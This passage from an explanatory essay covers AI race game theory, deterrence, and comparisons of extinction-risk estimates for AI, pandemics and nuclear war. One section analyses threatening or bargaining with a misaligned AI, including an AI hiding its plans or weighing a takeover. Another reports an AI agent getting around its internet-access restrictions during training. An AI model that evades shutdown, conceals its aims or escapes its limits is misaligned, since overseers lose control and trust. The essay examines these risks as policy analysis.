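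Tan proposes two ways of changing those rewards. The first is to make developers deposit money, which they would lose if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. The penalty would have to be twice D to align their incentives fully with both states' interests. Tan admits nobody could pay that much, though a smaller sum would still help. The second is to share the prize. In the example where a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, the loser would need a guaranteed share of about 49 per cent.

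### Whether losing would mean defeat, and whether restraint can spread

Tan assumes the winner of the race takes nearly everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this because dominance might require a large lead. A state slightly behind could catch up by copying or stealing the leader's models, and even a brilliant AI system would need factories to turn its designs into weapons. A very fast intelligence explosion could produce a bigger lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI.

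A modest consolation prize would not end the race in Tan's model, though. If the loser in the example got 30 per cent of the prize, a state would still go first whenever the prize was worth more than about 31, and here it is worth 100. If the loser got 45 per cent, the threshold would rise to 125 and the state would wait.

His other main assumption, that a state's restraint has no effect on its rival, matters more. If there is some chance that the rival will hold back too, a worse catastrophe does encourage restraint. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys if this state waits, and assume that otherwise neither state ever deploys. With a catastrophe valued at −1,000, waiting has an expected value of −200q, compared with −130 for going first, so waiting is better if q is below 65 per cent. That threshold rises to 82.5 per cent if the catastrophe is valued at −2,000, and to 96.5 per cent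 at −10,000.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival has already decided to race. He notes that a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, published by RAND, starts before the race begins and reaches a different conclusion. In their model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of coming first, because neither state gains by racing while the other holds back. In practice, this depends on whether each government can convince the other that it is holding back.

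The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related argument by scoring the possible outcomes for a state. In the usual argument for racing, a state scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both it and its rival hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower two of these scores, arguing that a race is more dangerous than its supporters think and that winning may bring less power.

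| This state's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 (was 4) | 1 (was 2) |

They conclude that racing is no longer always the better choice. But even with their scores, racing is never worse than holding back if the rival's choice is fixed, so their case depends on influencing that choice. Suppose the rival is 40 per cent likely to race if this state holds back and 90 per cent likely if this state races. Holding back then scores 1.8 on average and racing 1.2. The scores are meant only to rank the outcomes, so this calculation is just an illustration. In 2025 they thought that no full race to AGI was under way, and warned that believing in one could start it.

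They have other reasons to avoid a race. Solving the technical problem of alignment would not avert a preventive war or stop a dictator from misusing an obedient system. Laws, international agreements and safety research all take time. If a race doubled the pace of AI progress, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaced it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in no state's interest. They think deterrence deserves further study and could buy time, but would probably be temporary and might lead to war. They can't say whether deterrence would be more or less likely than a race to end in nuclear escalation. They also worry that governments would train AI systems to outwit rivals, which could make the systems more likely to seek power. They prefer international agreements with inspections and penalties, but acknowledge that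 few concrete proposals exist for enforcing them.

### Deterring an AI system, or bargaining with it

MAIM is a threat against the people who build AI. If they built a misaligned system anyway, somebody would have to influence the system itself, and threats might work less well on an AI than on a government.

A threat works only if whoever makes it can take away something the target values. Being switched off would stop an AI system from finishing its task, so the threat of a shutdown could deter it even if it felt no fear. But the system would also have to achieve more by obeying than by resisting. If people intended to delete it or change its goals whether or not it obeyed, the threat would give it no reason to cooperate.

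The threat would also have to be believable. People would need to notice that the system was misbehaving, find all its copies and shut them down. Deleting one copy might not matter to the system if its other copies were pursuing the same goal. If hospitals, banks and power companies relied on the system, switching it off would also hurt the people who made the threat, and the system might expect them to hesitate. Threats are therefore most promising against a fairly weak system that society can do without, but they could also teach it to hide its plans until it was stronger.

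Bargaining might work where threats do not. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, failure at zero, and a deal with people at d. If its chance of success is t, it gains from rebelling when:

100t > d

With no deal, d is zero and even a 1 per cent chance of success is worth taking. If people offered the system computing time for its own projects that it valued at 10, it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 10 per cent. How well such deals could work depends on the system's goals. A system with modest goals might get 90 per cent of what it valued from a small share of the world's resources, whereas one that always wanted more would require a larger offer than people could accept as its chances improved.

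The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they would have something to lose in a conflict. The main difficulty is that neither side could easily trust the other. An AI system might suspect that an offer was a test, since developers control what it sees and can alter its memory. People could not be sure that the system would keep its promise once it no longer needed them. A deal would be most useful early, if it persuaded a system to reveal that its aims differed from human aims while people could still correct the problem.

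### What governments and companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the reasoning in Tan's model, where a state sees little point in waiting if its rival will go ahead.

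Companies slowed down after some of their own systems misbehaved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training in August. In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, and the company paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. These pauses show that a leading company can stop some work while competitors continue. However, OpenAI was responding to accidents, and no rival had threatened it.

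On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Outside evaluators could eventually provide some of the evidence that rival states need, but a Chinese official would have little reason to trust inspectors American companies had invited.

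On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments are due to hold another exchange by November. Trump said soon after the announcement that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

None of this is the kind of deterrence that MAIM requires, because neither government has publicly said what kind of AI project it would attack. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China come closer, since they make it harder for a rival to build the most powerful systems. States might also be sabotaging each other's projects in secret, but sabotage that nobody knows about can't discourage anyone from starting one.

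The incident channel could still prevent a mistaken attack, for instance if one government told the other that an unusual burst of activity at a data centre was harmless. But the message would have to reach the right people, which Norway's warning to Russia in 1995 failed to do.

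## How analysts have compared the three risks

Hotlines, vaccine stockpiles and AI inspections compete for the same money and political attention, so governments need some idea of which danger is worst. Analysts have made at least five notable comparisons. The earliest was the informal Oxford survey of 2008. The philosopher Toby Ord gave his own estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), and the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. RAND (2024) reviewed six hazards for the US government. In October 2026 a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a list of 17 threats to health.

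| Comparison | Method | Period | Outcome counted | AI | Engineered disease | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Median answer to a questionnaire | To 2100 | Extinction | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Ord, 2020 | One author's judgement | 100 years | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Median forecast after debate | To 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 3% | 1% | 0.55% |
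| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Median forecast after debate | To 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| RAND, 2024 | Review of research | Mainly the next decade | Global catastrophe or extinction | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| Lancet Commission, 2026 | Health models and earlier forecasts | 2025 to 2100 | Healthy years lost, and extinction | 0.4% and 3%, from the tournament | No separate entry | "Extinction potential", but a low probability |

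The older estimates in the table reflect the time when they were made. In 2008 the median respondent gave molecular nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI each a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity. Ord's book came out in March 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading, and the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Ord explained his AI figure in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. He saw about a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that humanity would then fail to stay in charge of its future. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 10. He warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. AI and engineered disease could therefore change places in his ranking, since tripling his 1 in 30 for engineered disease gives 1 in 10, but nuclear war would stay well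 below both. His figures also allow for the efforts he expects people to make to prevent these disasters, so they are lower than they would be if nobody acted.

Congress ordered the RAND review in a 2022 law. Henry Willis and Anu Narayanan led the team, which covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. The team did not rank these risks by probability. Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, but researchers have nothing similar to count for AI. The team treated AI partly as something that could make other dangers worse, including nuclear war and pandemics.

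### The 2022 tournament

The tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or long-term risks in general. From June to October 2022, they made forecasts individually, then debated them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The organisers gave prizes for accurate short-term forecasts and for persuasive explanations. A correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded, so on distant questions the organisers also rewarded participants who accurately predicted others' forecasts.

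In the table below, a catastrophe is the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and the experts are specialists in the danger concerned. The last column divides the chance of catastrophe by the chance of extinction, to show roughly how often each group thought a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

| Danger | Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Share of catastrophes that end in extinction |
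|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| Nuclear war | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 1 in 15 |
| Engineered disease | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Engineered disease | Experts | 3% | 1% | 1 in 3 |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. These estimates are consistent, because a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would probably leave many survivors, while an AI system able to kill that many people might go on to kill the rest. The experts thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause either outcome.

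The groups disagreed most about engineered disease. The experts thought a catastrophe from it was about four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but they thought extinction was 100 times as likely. Most of that gap therefore reflects disagreement about whether quarantined islands, resistant individuals and remote villages would survive after hundreds of millions of people had died. The experts' figure for any one danger comes from a few dozen people at most, and dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what any single forecaster believed.

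### Why debate did not close the gap

After months of argument, the median expert still put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. Few people on either side had changed their minds much, even though they had read the same arguments, because they began with different assumptions. Many superforecasters treated extinction as an extraordinary claim and wanted each step towards it spelled out. People worried about AI tended to start from the idea of a superintelligence with the wrong goals and ask what would stop it.

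*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's smaller follow-up, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent about eight weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments. Neither group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 changed much. At the end, it was 20 per cent for the worried group and 0.12 per cent for the sceptics.

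Rosenberg's team also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides together. The best candidate was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the answer was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, the two sides were much closer, at about 40 and 30 per cent. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI might become dangerous.

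Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, and AI has advanced faster than most participants expected. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The median superforecaster had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups also underestimated how well AI would do on several standard tests, and the superforecasters were further off.

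This is a reason to distrust the low AI estimates to the extent that forecasters assumed slow progress. Suppose, with invented inputs, that a superforecaster reached 0.38 per cent by combining a 20 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2100 with a 1.9 per cent chance that it would then kill everyone. Raising the chance of superintelligence to 80 per cent would raise the total to about 1.5 per cent, still half the experts' estimate. Faster progress could not push the total above 1.9 per cent unless the forecaster also came to think that a superintelligence was more likely to kill everyone.

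Success at predicting AI benchmarks may also be weak evidence of an ability to predict extinction. In a 2025 review of the tournament's early results, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the questions with known answers. Participants who did well on those questions did not hold noticeably different views about the long-term risks from those who did worse.

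### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health had 35 members. Its leaders were Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. They presented the results in Berlin on 11 October 2026, after three years of work.

The Commission measured harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. To be listed, a threat had to account for at least a billion DALYs between 2025 and 2100, and policy had to be able to change the outcome. Anderson (2026) explains in *Is The World Ending?* that COVID-19 caused roughly 500 million DALYs, so a billion is equivalent to two such pandemics. Kanem called the definition deliberately inclusive, which is why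 the list includes obesity as well as nuclear war.

The main figures are for "amenable" DALYs, the difference in DALYs between the worst and best futures the Commission thought plausible. If a disease would cause 10 billion DALYs in the worst future and 7 billion in the best, 3 billion would count as amenable, because no policy would be likely to prevent the other 7 billion.

Obesity, together with poor diet and lack of exercise, has the highest figure, at 23.1 billion. Low educational attainment and income inequality come next, according to *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026). CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* gives a figure of 10.4 billion for malicious AI and describes this as about the same as obesity, but 23.1 billion is more than twice as much.

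The figures for different threats overlap, so adding them together would be a mistake. If poor schooling makes someone more likely to become obese and obesity shortens their life, the same lost years can be counted under both. The Commission expects all disease and injury to cause 246 billion DALYs between 2025 and 2100 if present trends continue.

The Commission judged that only two threats had "extinction potential", malicious AI and nuclear conflict followed by famine, and it thought both were unlikely to end humanity. Asteroids and supervolcanoes could in theory also cause extinction, but the members judged them too improbable this century to include. They left out mirror life because nobody has made it and they thought it was too early to quantify the danger.

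Engineered disease is missing from that pair partly because of how the Commission sorted the threats. Its pandemics entry covers natural ones, and it put bioweapons designed with AI under malicious AI. The Commission thinks AI could kill everyone with bioweapons, among other ways, but a reader who saw only the headings might think it had judged biology incapable of doing so.

The Commission had no historical record from which to estimate the probability of extinction through AI, so it took its figures from the 2022 tournament: 0.4 per cent from the superforecasters, rounded up from 0.38, and 3 per cent from the AI experts. Its members acknowledged a "wide divergence" among forecasters. But its October 2026 list still relies on what people thought about AI before ChatGPT existed, and newspapers that report the figures as a new finding give them too much weight.

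The German news article *Die größten Gefahren für die Menschheit* (Stoppel, 2026) says the Commission considers quite different threats even more serious than AI and nuclear war. Obesity is more serious than AI if the measure is avoidable loss of health. An editorial in *The Lancet* said the aim was to prompt action, not to rank the threats. The numbers would also make a poor ranking, because doctors have records of what obesity does to millions of people, while the estimate for AI describes an event that has never happened.

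Some rough arithmetic shows how a remote danger can reach the Commission's threshold. Suppose everyone on Earth died and each person lost 40 healthy years. The toll would be 320 billion DALYs. A 0.4 per cent chance of this is equivalent to 1.3 billion DALYs, and a 3 per cent chance to 9.6 billion. For nuclear war, the superforecasters' 0.074 per cent chance of extinction comes to only about 240 million. But they also gave a 4 per cent chance of a war that kills at least 800 million people, and that alone is worth about 1.3 billion. On this reckoning, nuclear war qualifies mainly because of wars that most people would survive, and AI could qualify on extinction alone. (The Commission used detailed health models, so its own figures need not match these.)

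DALYs also give no weight to the generations that extinction would prevent, which matter to many philosophers, because a person who is never born cannot lose any healthy years. Dockrill notes that education reduces the forecast burden of disease partly by slowing population growth, since fewer people means less illness. That makes sense for planning hospitals, but it means DALYs can't be used to settle whether extinction is far worse than the death of half of humanity.

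### What the 2023 statement claims

The best-known comparison of the three dangers is a one-sentence open letter that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023. It says the world should make it a priority to reduce the danger of extinction through AI, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The letter gives no numerical estimates of the risks. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

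The statement was short so that people who disagreed about the details could all sign it. It gives no probability or date, and "alongside" does not mean that AI is at least as dangerous as nuclear war. People who thought the risk from AI was 1 in 1,000 could sign it, and so could people who thought it was 1 in 2. The sentence also mentions extinction only in connection with AI, so a signatory could believe that no pandemic or nuclear war would kill everyone.

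The signed statement is good evidence that many people who know the technology well take the danger seriously, but it does not show what most AI researchers think, because nobody counted those who read it and declined to sign.

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. If AI systems took permanent control but kept billions of people alive, Ord would call it an existential catastrophe, but it would count as neither extinction nor a catastrophe under the tournament's definitions. The difference in time periods matters much less. At a steady yearly rate, Ord's 10 per cent over a century is about 8 per cent over the tournament's 78 years, which is still about 20 times the superforecasters' figure.

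The wording of a question can change people's estimates of risk. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control the AI, the median rose to 10 per cent, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the wider one that includes it. Different people answered each version, which could account for some of the difference, but the most likely explanation is that mentioning a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

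The tournament's organisers found a far larger effect among the public. College graduates who gave a percentage put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at a median of 5 per cent. When the organisers asked another group for odds and showed them examples of very rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. People who had never thought about the question had no stable belief to measure. Specialists have thought about it more, but they too are not used to distinguishing between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

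They also have no base rate, meaning a record of how often something has happened in similar cases. An insurer can learn from millions of car journeys, but humanity has never died out. Reaching 2100 without extinction from AI would do little to show which group was right, because both consider it very likely. The superforecasters put the chance at 99.6 per cent and the AI experts put it at 97 per cent.

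Survey results also depend on which experts are chosen. People who fear a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it, so specialists in extinction will probably express more alarm than people in other fields. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts, but only 9 per cent of its superforecasters, said they had attended a meeting of effective altruists, members of a movement that focuses heavily on these risks. However, specialists may be more alarmed because they understand the subject better. Superforecasters have good records, but mostly on questions that can be settled within a year or two.

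People who build AI have given higher figures. Anderson reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Spread evenly, that is at least 1 per cent a year, about 27 times the average yearly risk implied by the forecasts of the tournament's AI experts. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, which might include outcomes that most people survive. AI developers know more than outsiders about unreleased systems, but these figures are personal opinions, and AI scientists elsewhere hold different views.

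AI has the highest figure in every row of the first table that gives comparable numbers, but the five comparisons provide far fewer than five independent pieces of evidence. Ord worked at the Oxford institute that ran the 2008 survey, many of the tournament's experts belonged to the same intellectual circle, and the Lancet Commission reused the tournament's numbers.

### Where to count an AI-designed pathogen

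An analyst could count a virus that a terrorist designed with AI as either an AI risk or an engineered-disease risk. In an invented example, the chance of extinction this century is 1 per cent from AI without any pathogen, 0.5 per cent from an engineered pathogen made without AI, and 1.5 per cent from a pathogen designed with AI. The example assumes that at most one of the three can happen, to keep the sums simple.

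| Where the analyst counts the AI-designed pathogen | AI | Engineered disease | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI | 2.5% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Under engineered disease | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Under both | 2.5% | 2% | 4.5% |

The danger is the same in every row, but AI leads in one of the first two and disease in the other. Counting the pathogen under both inflates the sum by half. The usual rule for avoiding this is to add the two totals and subtract whatever appears in both:

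P(AI or disease) = P(AI) + P(disease) − P(both)

Here that is 2.5 + 2 − 1.5, which gives the correct 3 per cent.

Counting the pathogen under both AI and engineered disease is sometimes useful, as long as nobody adds the two results. The 2.5 per cent is the danger a government could avoid by making AI perfectly safe, and the 2 per cent is the danger it could avoid through perfect protection against engineered disease. Screening DNA orders might stop the terrorist's virus even if analysts classified it as an AI risk.

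The Lancet Commission's categories of nuclear and AI risk overlap. The passages quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* list autonomous nuclear weapons among the dangers of malicious AI, and the use of nuclear weapons by AI among the causes of nuclear conflict, so a war started by an AI system could fall under either heading. The Commission's "malicious" AI also includes a misaligned system that escapes human control, which could happen without anyone intending harm. Its figure for AI is therefore not comparable with an estimate of deliberate misuse alone.

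### Whether the numbers are worth having

In *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed methods ranging from surveys and individual opinion to models that break a disaster into steps. They found no single best method. Their main complaint was that researchers often kept citing figures from poor applications of a method when better ones were available. After repeated citation, readers can forget that a figure began as a guess in a conference questionnaire.

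The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability from past frequencies or from a well-tested theory, such as the physics of asteroid orbits. They say neither is available for extinction from AI, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement alone. They conclude that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a judgement that others have no good reason to share.

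They also doubt that a good forecasting record helps with very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 unlikely events a 1 per cent chance each when the true chance is 1 in 10,000. Even if the forecaster were right, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none of the events happened, so their not happening would not show that the forecasts were too high. This is a strong objection to treating 0.38 per cent as a measurement, and an equally strong one to being confident that the risk is zero.

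The philosopher David Thorstad has argued in a series of blog posts that researchers exaggerate several of these risks, including engineered pandemics. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he makes a separate point about what follows if the high estimates are right. Let r be the risk of extinction in each century, always the same, and v the value of each century that humanity survives. The expected value of the future is:

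v(1 − r) / r

If r is 20 per cent, the future is worth four centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If r is 0.2 per cent, the future is worth 499 centuries, and removing this century's risk raises that to 500. The gain is one century in both cases. When the risk is higher, removing it for this century improves the chance of survival more, but the future being protected is shorter, because a later disaster is likely to end it soon.

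Someone who thinks the risk is very high therefore can't assume that preventing extinction now would secure an enormous future unless they also have a reason to expect much lower risk later, such as better institutions or safe AI. Thorstad's argument is much weaker if the aim is to protect people who are already alive. For them, removing a 20 per cent risk does 100 times as much good as removing a 0.2 per cent risk.

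Defenders of the numbers reply that governments have to set priorities anyway, and that vague words hide disagreement without removing it. Ord gave this as a reason for publishing his estimates, and a case from American intelligence supports him. In 1951 analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant a chance of about 65 per cent. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

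Giving a rough number also lets other people find mistakes in the reasoning behind it. Because Ord multiplied 50 per cent by 20 per cent, a critic can accept the first figure, for AI progress, and dispute only the second, for the chance of losing control. Critics can't do that with a warning that AI is "a grave threat". This defence of rough numbers works only if analysts publish the range and the reasoning with the number, and journalists and campaigners often omit both when they repeat it.

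Deciding where to spend money requires estimating how well each programme would work, as well as how large each risk is. A programme that halved a risk of 0.1 per cent would lower it by 0.05 percentage points, which is more than the 0.03 points gained by cutting a risk of 3 per cent by a hundredth. For AI in particular, a programme's effect may be as hard to judge as the risk itself.
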